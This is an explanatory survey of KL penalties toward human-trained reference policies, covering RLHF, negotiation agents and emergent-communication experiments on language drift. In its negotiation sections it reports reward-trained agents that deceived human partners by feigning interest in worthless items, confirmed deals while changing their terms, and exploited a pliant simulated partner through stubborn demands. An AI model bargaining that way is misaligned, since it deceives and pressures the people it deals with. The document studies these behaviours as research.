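# KL penalties toward a human-trained reference policy, from negotiation agents to RLHF

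## Reference policies, KL divergence and the norms at stake

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and making the actions that led to reward more likely. When such an agent has to talk or play with people, its language and conduct tend to drift away from theirs, because the reward usually measures task success and not similarity to human behavior. A common remedy starts with training a second model on recorded data to predict what people did. Engineers then freeze this model, called the reference policy. During reward training, they subtract from the agent's reward a penalty that grows as its choices depart from those of the reference policy. This is called a KL penalty because the departure is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

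Chat models are the best-known application. Their makers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model, a network fitted to people's judgements of which output is better. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include a KL penalty. Researchers have also applied the penalty to generated melodies and to the board game Diplomacy. They mostly wanted fluent output, or play that human partners could coordinate with. The penalty may or may not also preserve human norms, the shared expectations of conduct that people follow and enforce, such as fair division and honesty. That depends partly on the penalty's mathematics.

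### Policies, imitation and self-play

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Imitation learning, also called supervised training or behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy until it predicts what people did in the recorded situations. Reward training raises the probability of actions that led to reward, whether or not people would take them. This training needs far more practice than people could supply, so the agent often practises in self-play, with copies of itself or other trained agents.

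Imitation alone tends to give human-like but weak agents. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls. It negotiated fluently but compromised too readily. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a chess model that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to play below their average level except in very fast games.

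Reward training is therefore appealing, and in chess and Go it needs no human data. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play that converges reaches an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. No opponent can exploit a policy from any equilibrium of such a game.

This guarantee doesn't hold when agents must cooperate. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) treats a convention as one of several equilibria in a coordination game. For example, driving on the left works if everyone does it, and so does driving on the right. Agents that train together settle on one of these equilibria, but the reward doesn't indicate which one people outside the training group use. In the paper's traffic game, where ten agents steer across a grid toward goals, agents from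 separate training runs settled on opposite sides of the road. Agents scored well with their training partners but worse with agents that had learned to drive on the other side.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that self-play can miss human conventions even with infinite compute and memory. For example, agents free to invent their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English. There is also evidence from the seven-player version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for this game without human data. A lone agent built on human data did extremely badly against six copies of it. One copy also underperformed against six agents built on human data, though no people played in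 the test.

Drift can also occur when a model trains without a partner. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that if only reward counts, the best policy for a language model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Human speech varies, but a reward that scores texts one at a time does not measure variety.

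### KL divergence in both directions

For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The KL divergence of p from q is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from p. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

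Take a situation with two possible actions. The reference policy, π_ref, gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and reward training has moved the agent's policy, π, to (0.9, 0.1). Then:

KL(π, π_ref) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(π_ref, π) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

KL(π, π_ref) averages over the agent's own choices, so it penalizes doing what the reference policy rarely does. KL(π_ref, π) averages over the reference policy's choices and penalizes failing to do what that policy does. The gap widens if the agent abandons the second action and plays (1, 0), which makes KL(π_ref, π) infinite but KL(π, π_ref) only ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

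The standard RLHF penalty uses KL(π, π_ref), which Lambert calls the reverse KL. With this direction, an agent can give up a human habit and incur only a limited penalty. If the reference policy takes an action with probability p, and the agent drops that action while keeping the others in proportion, the divergence is −ln(1 − p), which is about 0.69 nats for something people do half the time and 2.3 nats for something they do nine times in ten. It is less clear how much the direction matters in practice. Jacob and colleagues used both directions in different game-playing algorithms and did not find the exact form critical.

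### The penalized objective and its optimum

With the penalty, the agent maximizes

E[r] − β KL(π, π_ref)

where E[r] is the expected reward under π and β is the weight of the penalty. In practice, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract β · ln(π/π_ref) from the reward of each text that the model samples, which averages out to the same thing. Notation varies. The Diplomacy papers write λ for β and "anchor policy" for the reference policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, maximize E[r]/c − KL, and multiplying through by c shows that their c is β.

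The optimum has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Write both terms as one sum over actions a and take out −β:

E[r] − β KL(π, π_ref) = −β Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / [π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)] )

The quantities in square brackets do not sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Divide each by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β), and name the result π*:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

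The objective then equals −β KL(π, π*) + β ln Z. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is nonnegative and equals zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z:

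π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds between two actions by a factor that depends only on their difference in reward. The odds therefore stay the same when the rewards are equal and otherwise shift toward the action with the higher reward, however common the other action is among people.

Suppose one action pays 1 and the only alternative pays 0. The table gives the probability of the better-paid action at the optimum.

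| β | Reference probability 0.5 | Reference probability 0.01 | Reference probability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.027 | 0 |
| 0.455 | 0.900 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.996 | 0 |

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every action, so the policy approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks toward zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward action among those the reference policy allows. An action with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies its reward factor by zero. This hard limit rarely applies to language models, because their output layer normally gives every token some positive probability. An action with a reference probability of 1% can still end up with most of the probability, as the bottom row shows.

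The penalty also limits the total drift, KL(π*, π_ref), to at most the gain in expected reward divided by β, because π* does at least as well as π_ref on the penalized objective. Jacob and colleagues prove a related bound for a search procedure in multiplayer games, where each player's reward depends on the others' actions. All of this describes a perfectly optimized agent, and real training may stop short of that. Ziegler and colleagues compared their models with the estimated optimum and found a significant gap after two million training samples, which longer training largely closed.

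### Three ways of staying near human data

The KL penalty applies in every situation the agent reaches, including those that no person in the data faced. In those cases it relies on the reference policy's prediction of what people would do. The penalty also pulls the agent toward whatever else the reference policy learned. Lambert notes that in RLHF the reference policy is usually a model already trained to follow instructions, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reward training, which makes it a less direct stand-in for human behaviour.

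Supervised updates mixed into reward training use the human data directly. Lewis and colleagues made one imitation update on human dialogues after every four reward updates. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead added a term to the training objective for predicting a small sample of observed actions. Such updates reduce the divergence in the other direction, from the human data to the agent. They directly affect the policy only in the recorded situations, whether or not the agent ever visits them, though what it learns there may carry over to similar situations. In the traffic game, combining supervised and reward training let agents learn which side of the road to use from data too sparse for imitation alone. In theory, forcing agreement with the data can create equilibria that the original game lacks. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five agents who earn reward for matching one another's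 choice of A or B. If one agent is forced always to choose A, the other four choosing B becomes a stable outcome.

A partner frozen at the imitation policy influences the learner through the reward. Lewis and colleagues updated only one of two negotiators and kept the other as the fixed imitation model, because updating both had led the models away from human language. The learner then has to write messages that get results from a listener trained on human dialogue. The reward doesn't penalize the message itself, so a garbled sentence or a lie that wins a concession earns the full reward. These negotiators were trained with the frozen partner and supervised updates, but without a KL penalty.

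Starting reward training from an imitation policy is a weaker measure than any of these, because it doesn't limit how far the agent can then move from that policy. In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) found that self-play starting from an imitation policy still produced policies that departed from human-compatible equilibria.

Jaques and colleagues first circulated their KL penalty for sequence models of melodies and molecules in November 2016, and Lewis and colleagues followed with the negotiation agents in June 2017. Ziegler and colleagues presented their RLHF penalty in September 2019 and credited Jaques and colleagues for it. Jacob and colleagues brought a KL penalty to Diplomacy in December 2021.

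### Norms that cost something to keep

Driving on the left requires no sacrifice from a driver once everyone else does it, but some other norms require a sacrifice each time a person upholds them. The standard laboratory example is the ultimatum game, in which two players divide a sum of money. The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; if not, both get nothing. Both know these rules, and experimenters typically run the game only once, so that a responder cannot hope to earn better offers later. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this offers the least possible. But people often reject low offers. Rejection is a costly punishment because a responder who turns down 1 out of 10 gives up 1 to deny the proposer 9.

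The penalty affects the two kinds of norm differently. Rival driving conventions can earn equal reward in training, so a slight pull toward human data can be enough to select the human one. In the ultimatum game, accepting a positive offer always pays the responder more than rejecting it, so the optimal policy under the penalty rejects such offers less often than humans do, by an amount that depends on the sum at stake and on β.

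Human-looking behaviour is different from norm-following behaviour. Behaviour is human-looking when it is probable given the record of what people did, and a KL penalty discourages departures from an estimate of what is probable in this sense. Norm-following behaviour meets the expectations people hold one another to, even when this requires a sacrifice. Ziegler and colleagues say their penalty is meant to keep the model's outputs varied, to keep them in the range where the reward model is valid, and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. All three purposes concern how the text looks or whether the reward can be trusted.

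The negotiation agents of Lewis and colleagues show that a policy can seem human without following human norms. Few of their human partners seemed to realize that they were talking to a machine. Yet the agents sometimes feigned interest in an item worth nothing to them, to give it up later as a concession, although people in the training data were generally honest. Some would call that ordinary bargaining, and the norm against it is certainly looser than the norm against breaking a deal. Human data also contain lies and greedy offers, and a reference policy that models the data accurately reproduces them at about the human rate.

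A low KL divergence is weak evidence on this point too, because the divergence is usually averaged over everything the agent does. If a norm matters in one situation in a thousand, and the agent stops taking an action there that people take half the time, the average rises by only about 0.0007 nats.

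## Negotiation agents of 2017 and 2018: a frozen partner and supervised updates

In June 2017, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech published negotiation agents that relied only on a frozen partner and supervised updates to stay close to human data, with no KL penalty. The agents' English stayed mostly intact during reward training, but they bargained harder, and people closed fewer deals with them than with an agent trained only to imitate.

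### The task and the imitation model

Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and must agree on who gets what. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 over the whole pool. Every item has value for at least one player and some have value for both, so the two can't both score 10. But they can often both do well, because a player who cares mainly about hats loses few points by giving up the balls. The players chat in free text and then separately enter the division they think they agreed on. If their entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns, a player may also end the talk without a deal, in which case both score zero.

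Lewis and colleagues collected their human dialogues on 2,236 such scenarios from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns and 7.6 words per turn, and 80.1% ended in agreement.

The imitation model is a recurrent neural network, which processes text in order and keeps a running summary of it. It takes the item counts and one player's values as input and predicts both players' words token by token, so it can simulate a whole conversation. A separate part of the network predicts the division of items from the finished dialogue.

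### Reward training and planning

Reward training started from the imitation model. The learner talked with a frozen copy, both entered a division, and the learner received its score r. REINFORCE, a standard training method, then gave each token that the learner had written a credit of

γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

where μ is the running average of earlier scores, T is the length of the dialogue, t is the token's position and γ is 0.95. A positive credit raises the token's probability in that context and a negative credit lowers it. Late tokens count most: a token 20 places before the end gets about 36% of the final token's credit. The whole run used 4,086 simulated conversations, with the supervised updates mixed in.

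The team also gave some agents a planning procedure called rollouts, which runs during the negotiation and leaves the network unchanged. At each turn, the agent samples ten candidate messages from its own model. It simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each candidate, also using its own network to predict the partner's replies, and sends the candidate with the highest average score. Each score is weighted by the model's probability for the division it predicts, because the agents score nothing if they enter conflicting divisions.

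### The press story about a secret language

Lewis and colleagues wrote on Facebook's engineering blog that when they updated both agents, the pair developed their own language for negotiating. The researchers meant to prevent this by training on humanlike language.

Later that summer, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down its robots for inventing a language, and many suggested that the researchers had acted out of fear. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), which includes an interview with Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's five authors, calls these reports untrue. The researchers changed the training set-up because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and the research continued. Statements from 2017 are consistent with this. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, despite its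 headline, quotes Batra as explaining that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". The Independent quotes Mike Lewis, the first author, as saying "our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

One of the odd messages read "i i can i i i everything else", which Kahn translates as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. The repetition may have encoded a number, but Lewis and colleagues published no measurements of the joint training, so the message is only anecdotal evidence of drift. Later experiments on emergent communication studied drift in jointly trained speakers and listeners.

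### Results against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on scenarios not used in training. Each agent negotiated with the imitation model and with Mechanical Turk workers, whom the researchers told that their partners were human. Each pair of scores in the table gives the agent's average first, then the person's.

| Agent | Agreement with the imitation model | Agreement with people | Scores with people, failed deals counted as 0 | Scores with people, agreed deals only |
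|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 87.9% | 76.5% | 4.7 and 5.8 | 6.2 and 7.6 |
| Reward training (RL) | 89.9% | 67.3% | 4.3 and 5.0 | 6.4 and 7.5 |
| Imitation with rollouts | 92.9% | 72.1% | 5.2 and 5.4 | 7.1 and 7.4 |
| RL with rollouts | 94.4% | 57.2% | 4.6 and 4.2 | 8.0 and 7.1 |

Pursuing reward made agents more likely to reach a deal with the imitation model but less likely to reach one with people. The agent that combined RL and rollouts reached a deal in 94.4% of its conversations with the model and 57.2% of those with people.

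How the agents compare depends on whether failed negotiations count. An agent's overall score, which counts failures as zero, is roughly its score on agreed deals times its agreement rate. For RL with rollouts, that is 8.0 × 0.572 ≈ 4.6. All three reward-seeking agents beat the imitation agent on agreed deals, but only the imitation model with rollouts beats it overall, and both agents trained with RL score slightly below it. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning beats supervised training in negotiations with humans therefore holds for agreed deals but not for all dialogues. RL with rollouts was the only agent to outscore its human partners. Its overall score was no better than the imitation agent's, but its partners averaged 1.6 points less than the imitation agent's partners.

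When the agent using RL and rollouts reached a deal, the deal was Pareto optimal 82.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the imitation agent. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other division would improve one side's score without lowering the other's.

Language changed much less than these agreement rates did. Lewis and colleagues measured the change by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, and is lower on human text when the model predicts people better. Reward training raised perplexity on the test dialogues from 5.47 to 5.86. The KL divergence of human language from the agent's, the direction that supervised updates reduce, therefore rose by ln(5.86/5.47) ≈ 0.07 nats per token. Lewis and colleagues point out that such a change may reflect different decisions about what to offer rather than worse English.

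The paper also reports how highly each agent ranks the messages that people actually sent, among 2,083 human messages. The average rank was 522 for imitation and 518 after reward training, so training did no harm by this measure. With rollouts, it was 844 without reward training and 860 with it. Rollouts moved the choice of whole messages much further from human choices than reward training did.

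### Why people left with nothing

Lewis and colleagues attribute the failed deals largely to aggressive tactics. The reward-seeking agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. Dialogues between people and the agent with RL and rollouts averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent. According to the paper, people often preferred getting zero points to giving in to an uncompromising opponent.

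Training did not prepare the agents for this. Failed deals did count against the learner, and some simulated deals must have failed, since two imitation models agreed only 87.9% of the time. But in simulation, stubbornness raised the learner's score without making failed deals more common. After reward training, the learner and its frozen partner agreed slightly more often, 89.9% of the time.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018) had the same problem with their own agents in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. Their imitation partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed with a partner who would not compromise at all. The imitation partner probably gave in because people seldom face such a relentless opponent when bargaining with each other, so its training data had few examples of how they react to one. Laroche (2017), in *The Complex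 Negotiation Dialogue Game*, took the Facebook results as a sign that negotiating skill learned against simulated users transfers poorly to real ones, even when the simulator learned from human data.

A KL penalty would have discouraged the learner from repeating demands more often than the imitation model does, which might have kept it more flexible. It would not have changed the partner, which would still have given in to repeated demands.

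### Was it costly punishment?

The walk-aways look like rejections in the ultimatum game, because a person gives up points and the stubborn partner gets nothing. Most people also seem to have believed the partner was human, so they had someone to punish. But the experiment leaves several other explanations open.

The 42.8% of dialogues that failed with the most aggressive agent include those where the two sides entered conflicting divisions. The paper doesn't report how many of these there were, and some of the people in them may have thought they had a deal.

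It is also unclear whether people lost money by refusing a deal. During data collection, workers earned $0.15 per dialogue plus a $0.05 bonus for a maximal score, so a deal worth 4 points paid the same as no deal, and quitting saved time. The paper doesn't say whether the same pay applied in the tests with agents. If it did, most people who walked away gave up points but no money, unlike a responder in the ultimatum game.

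Unlike responders in the ultimatum game, people also couldn't see how unequal an offer was, because each player's values were private. A person facing a demand for both hats couldn't tell whether the pair was worth 2 points to the partner or 10. People could still object to the partner's refusal to compromise, which may well offend a sense of fairness.

Frustration alone would produce the same result. Besides repeating demands, the agent with RL and rollouts sometimes opened a message with "Deal" and then proposed a different division, which frustrated its human partners. People might leave because the agent seemed to ignore what they said. Lewis and colleagues describe people refusing to capitulate but did not measure fairness motives. To distinguish punishment from frustration, an experiment would need to pay people for every point, record the offer on the table when they quit, and include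 partners they knew were programs.

### Feigned interest in worthless items

In one published example, the agent with RL and rollouts valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. It offered its human partner the ball for the hats and four books. When the partner objected, it gave up the books and kept the hats, scoring 10 points to the partner's 6. Lewis and colleagues report many such cases and conclude that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to.

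They note that a deceptive message is likely to have a low probability under the model, because the human data were mostly honest, although it may earn a high reward. The agent could still favor such a message, because the model's probabilities determine only which ten candidates it considers, and it chooses among them by simulated score alone. If a misleading message has a 5% chance of coming up in each sample, it appears at least once in ten samples with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If it gets the best simulated score whenever it appears, the agent sends it about eight times as often as the model alone would.

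The supervised updates could not prevent this, because they changed the network during training and the planner chooses afterwards. A KL penalty used only in training would not prevent it either. Jacob and colleagues later added a penalty to the search itself in their work on Diplomacy.

REINFORCE may have contributed too, since it raises the probability of any message that precedes a good score. But follow-up work provides some further evidence that the planner was a cause. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) looked for messages that seem to confirm an agreement while changing its terms, and found them only in models that used rollouts.

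It is harder to say how much deception there was. Lewis and colleagues don't report how often the pure imitation agent asked for worthless items, and an agent that had misread the items' values could make the same request by mistake and drop it later. It is also unclear how unusual the tactic is among people, since their Facebook post calls it one "that people use regularly".

### Separating strategy from wording

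Reward training of this kind can also damage the agent's language, because the same parameters govern what the agent offers and how it phrases the offer, and REINFORCE credits every token in a successful dialogue. If an ungrammatical demand wins the hats, training makes both the demand and its bad grammar more likely. Two projects responded by confining reward training to strategy.

Yarats and Lewis built an agent that picks one of 50 codes as a plan before it picks words. The network learned these codes by predicting the messages that follow a given message and the eventual deal, without having to reproduce the message itself. Differently worded messages with the same effect therefore tend to share a code. Another part of the model, trained on human dialogues, turns the code into a sentence. Reward training then adjusts only the choice of code. The method's KL term belongs to the supervised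 stage, where it helps fit the codes to the likely deal, and doesn't hold the agent near a reference policy.

Yarats and Lewis compared this agent with models in which reward training could change every parameter, with and without supervised updates. Training every parameter produced high rewards but poor language. Training only the choice of code also raised the reward, and perplexity on human dialogues stayed low. They explain that a learner can earn a high reward with uninterpretable strings of tokens that its partner never saw in training. Freezing the partner preserves its English but doesn't make it respond sensibly to gibberish.

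The restricted agent also repeated itself less. It sent the same message twice in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for the model that combined reward training on all parameters with supervised updates, the recipe closest to the one from June.

People noticed less difference when they rated their partner's language from 1 to 5 in a test with 1,415 dialogues. Reward training lowered the planning agent's rating from 3.68 to 3.60 and a word-by-word agent's from 3.56 to 3.52, while human partners got 3.85. The planning agent's average score against people rose from 5.42 to 6.26. Yarats and Lewis don't report agreement rates with people, so it's unclear whether fewer people walked away.

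He et al. separated strategy from wording more strictly. Their system uses hand-written rules to translate each incoming message into a coarse dialogue act, such as "propose, price 50". A network then chooses the next act, and a third component retrieves a suitable sentence from the human dialogues and fills in the numbers. Reward training changes only the network that chooses acts, so the agent's sentences still come from people.

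He and colleagues tested their method on the item-division task and on a new task in which a buyer and a seller haggle over goods advertised on Craigslist. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) classes the item task as integrative, because trades can benefit both sides, and the price task as distributive, because one side's gain is the other's loss. On both tasks, He and colleagues trained against a frozen imitation partner. For comparison, they gave the same kind of reward training, without supervised updates, to agents that generate text word by word. Human participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour.

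| Partner | Items: rating | Items: agreement | Prices: rating | Prices: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.6 | 78% | 4.3 | 91% |
| Imitation, words | 3.8 | 70% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Trained for own gain, words | 1.7 | 33% | 1.7 | 31% |
| Imitation, acts | 3.2 | 67% | 3.3 | 84% |
| Trained for own gain, acts | 2.8 | 38% | 2.8 | 22% |
| Imitation, acts, with hand-written rules | 4.2 | 72% | 3.6 | 75% |

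The word-by-word agents collapsed into repetition. On the price task, three sentences made up 81.6% of the output from the agent trained for its own gain. On the item task, such agents typically picked an offer and repeated one demand for it. A frozen partner alone did not prevent this, which suggests that the supervised updates did much to keep the 2017 agents fluent. The evidence isn't clean, because He and colleagues did not run a matching version that kept the updates.

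Choosing dialogue acts instead of words kept the language usable but did not make the bargaining more human. The agent trained for its own gain refused to move from its offer, and on the price task it closed even fewer deals than the word-by-word agent, although its reward for a failed negotiation was −1. That penalty did not matter because the imitation partner, as with the Facebook agents, gave in too easily.

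These refusals are also poor evidence of costly punishment. The price agent's closed deals gave it an average utility of 1.00, which means that they closed at its target price. On the paper's scale, such a deal gives the other side a utility of −1, the same as no deal, so people who turned it down lost no utility under the task's scoring.

The agent in the bottom row of the table, which uses hand-written rules, did better. A model trained on human dialogues predicts the type of each act, and the rules fix its content. When negotiating prices, the agent makes counter-offers that split the difference between the two sides. When dividing items, it gives up whatever is worth least to it relative to its partner. People reached agreement with it 72% of the time on the item task, and each side averaged 5.2 points. The rules restored the tendency to make small concessions, which reward training against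 an imitation partner had removed.

He and colleagues also trained agents against a simulated partner to reach equal outcomes, using a reward that shrank as the gap between the two sides' utilities grew. This mostly failed when the agents negotiated with people. For the act-based agent on the item task, the gap in average scores was 0.2 points after imitation and 1.2 after fairness training. The gap widened in three of the four comparisons across tasks and agent types, with the word-by-word agent on items as the exception. The published gaps are differences between averages, in which lopsided deals in opposite directions cancel out, so the imitation agents may look fairer than they were.

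## Emergent communication, 2017 to 2020: what a KL term did and did not stop

Researchers on emergent communication study the joint training that Lewis and colleagues avoided by freezing one negotiator. They give agents a shared reward that depends on understanding each other's messages, then examine the code that develops. The games are simple enough that researchers can check whether a message is grammatical and true, and whether a person understands it. Between 2017 and 2020, several teams tried to keep these codes close to English, some with a KL term. The KL term helped most with grammar and much less with how well people understood the messages.

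### Codes that people cannot read

The usual test is a referential game. A speaker sees a target, such as a picture, and sends a message. A listener reads the message and tries to pick the target out of several candidates. Both earn the same reward when the listener is right. If the agents train from scratch, the symbols gain meaning only through use.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a two-way version with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent sees the object, and the other knows which two attributes it has to report and asks about them. They exchange single symbols for two rounds, and then the questioner guesses the two attributes.

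The agents learned to play almost perfectly with the training objects, but how they did so depended on their vocabulary. With 64 symbols each, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent an arbitrary pair of symbols to identify each object. These pairs didn't carry over to new objects, and the questioner got both attributes right for only 25.6% of objects outside the training set. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for questions and four for answers, and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. The agents now settled on a regular code, in which the questioner used one symbol to ask for the colour and each symbol sent in reply stood for a colour. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%.

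Agents earn the same reward on the training objects whether they give each object a serial number or describe it, so the reward does not favor descriptions. Limiting the agents' vocabulary and memory can make their code regular, but a person still cannot read it without a key.

### A reference that never sees the picture

Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, brought in human data through a KL term. Their speaker saw a photo and wrote a message of up to 14 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The listener had to find the photo among 128. The term is

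KL( q(m|t), p(m) )

where q(m|t) is the speaker's probability of sending message m for target t, and p(m) is the message's probability under a language model trained on human photo captions. The learned policy comes first, as in the standard RLHF penalty.

This language model is not given the photo, so it can measure how much a message resembles a caption but not whether it fits the picture. Havrylov and Titov warned that the word "red" might not refer to red in the agents' code. Similarly, a speaker could describe every cat photo as if it showed a dog, and vice versa. If cats and dogs are equally common in the game, the average penalty would be the same as for accurate descriptions, because the speaker would send the same sentences equally often.

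The term also works against the task. Averaged over photos, it splits into two parts:

average KL( q(m|t), p(m) ) = I(m; t) + KL( q(m), p(m) )

Here q(m) is the speaker's overall distribution of messages, and I(m; t) is the mutual information, the number of nats a message conveys about the photo. The first part penalizes informative messages, and the second penalizes language that differs from captions overall. A listener needs at least ln 128 ≈ 4.85 nats to always find the right photo among 128, so a speaker that never fails has at least that much divergence, however good its English.

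Adding the KL term lowered the listener's success at finding the target from 95.65% to 52.51%, compared with less than 1% for guessing. A listener trained on human captions also scored 52.51%, so the penalized messages were about as informative as captions. Deleting the most important word from a penalized message lowered the target's probability by 0.258 on average, compared with 0.287 for human captions and 0.193 for unpenalized messages. This suggests that the KL term concentrated information in a few content words, as English does. But the listeners in these tests were all networks, which can learn a code whose words don't have their English meanings.

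### Fluent English with missing content

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game to measure lost meaning. One network translates a French photo caption into English, and a second translates the English into German. Both start as ordinary translation models trained on transcribed talks. The first network is then rewarded with the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence, while the second keeps learning from the English it receives. The English can drift because the reward depends only on the German. Every photo also has a human English caption, against which the drift can be measured.

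BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Reward training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 and lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. In 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation has "child", one trained model wrote "punk" instead. In the published examples, the second network still produced the German word for child. Nothing in the training data linked the two English words, so the new meaning must have arisen during reward training.

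Lee and colleagues tried two remedies. They first rewarded the English message for its log-probability under a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, which brought the English score back up to 21.63. They then also rewarded the message for matching the photo, as judged by a separate network trained on images and captions. This visual grounding raised the English score to 23.65 and the German score from 26.88 to 27.87.

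The language-model reward mostly repaired grammar. When the human translation contained a determiner such as "the", the first network produced it 57% of the time after plain reward training and 72% with the language-model reward. Nouns barely improved, from 38% to 39%, and adjectives got worse, from 32% to 21%. Grounding brought adjectives back to 33%. In one example, the network trained with the language-model reward but no grounding described an old man in a jacket and left out that the jacket was black, an omission that the language-model reward does not penalize. Messages produced without grounding were slightly more probable under a language model than grounded ones, though further from the human translations.

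The case for grounding is weaker than these examples suggest. An ungrounded agent whose language model was trained on photo captions instead of Wikipedia had an English score of 25.05, higher than the grounded agent with the Wikipedia model. Grounding still helped by 1.1 to 2.0 points with every language model that Lee and colleagues tried.

### Likelihood rewards and full KL penalties

A reward for likelihood under a language model is one half of a KL penalty. Writing out the penalty shows the other half:

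−β KL(π, π_ref) = β E[ln π_ref(m)] + β H(π)

The policy's entropy, H(π) = −E[ln π(m)], is higher when its messages vary more. With only the likelihood term, the best policy always sends the message with the highest value of r + β ln π_ref. Suppose two messages earn equal task reward and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The full penalty keeps the 60/40 mix, whereas the likelihood term alone leads the agent to send the first message every time.

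Lee and colleagues also gave their agent a separate entropy bonus with its own weight, α. The optimum is then proportional to

π_ref^(β/α) · exp(r/α)

which matches the KL optimum when α = β. If α is half of β, the reference probabilities are squared, and 60/40 becomes 69/31. A small entropy bonus therefore exaggerates whatever is already common. This may be part of the reason why the agent with the language-model reward overused frequent tokens, especially quotation marks.

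More entropy can also do harm. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried a full KL penalty in the same translation game, with a language model trained on photo captions as the reference. It produced worse German and English than unconstrained reward training. When they removed the penalty's entropy term and kept the likelihood term, the German and English scores were both better than with unconstrained training. They concluded that the entropy term was mainly responsible for the harm, since more exploration makes the drift worse.

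The choice of reference probably matters here. This language model did not see the French sentence, so its probabilities were spread over every kind of caption, and the entropy term rewarded the agent for varying its translation of a single sentence. A translation model would concentrate its probability on a few good translations, so a penalty toward it would discourage such variety. The result is therefore evidence against using a reference that does not see the source sentence, more than against KL penalties in general. Lu and colleagues published results for only one setting, β = 0.1, though they say that other values did no better.

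### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman at DeepMind tested a KL term with human listeners in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020). Their game uses pairs of clip-art scenes. The speaker starts as a network trained on human captions to describe a single scene. Reward training then updates the speaker together with a listener that has to choose between the two scenes. The KL term, with a weight of 0.1, penalizes departure from the original captioning network. The paper credits the term to Havrylov and Titov but doesn't state the direction of the divergence.

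Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of language drift:

- Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. They measure it by the log-probability of the message under a general language model.
- Semantic drift is a loss of fit between the message and the target, as when one of their speakers used "tree" for the ground. They measure it by the message's log-probability under a model that sees the target, and by its word overlap with human captions.
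- Pragmatic drift is a gap between the interpretation that the speaker relies on and the one a person gives the message. Their rough measure is the success rate of the co-trained listener minus that of people.

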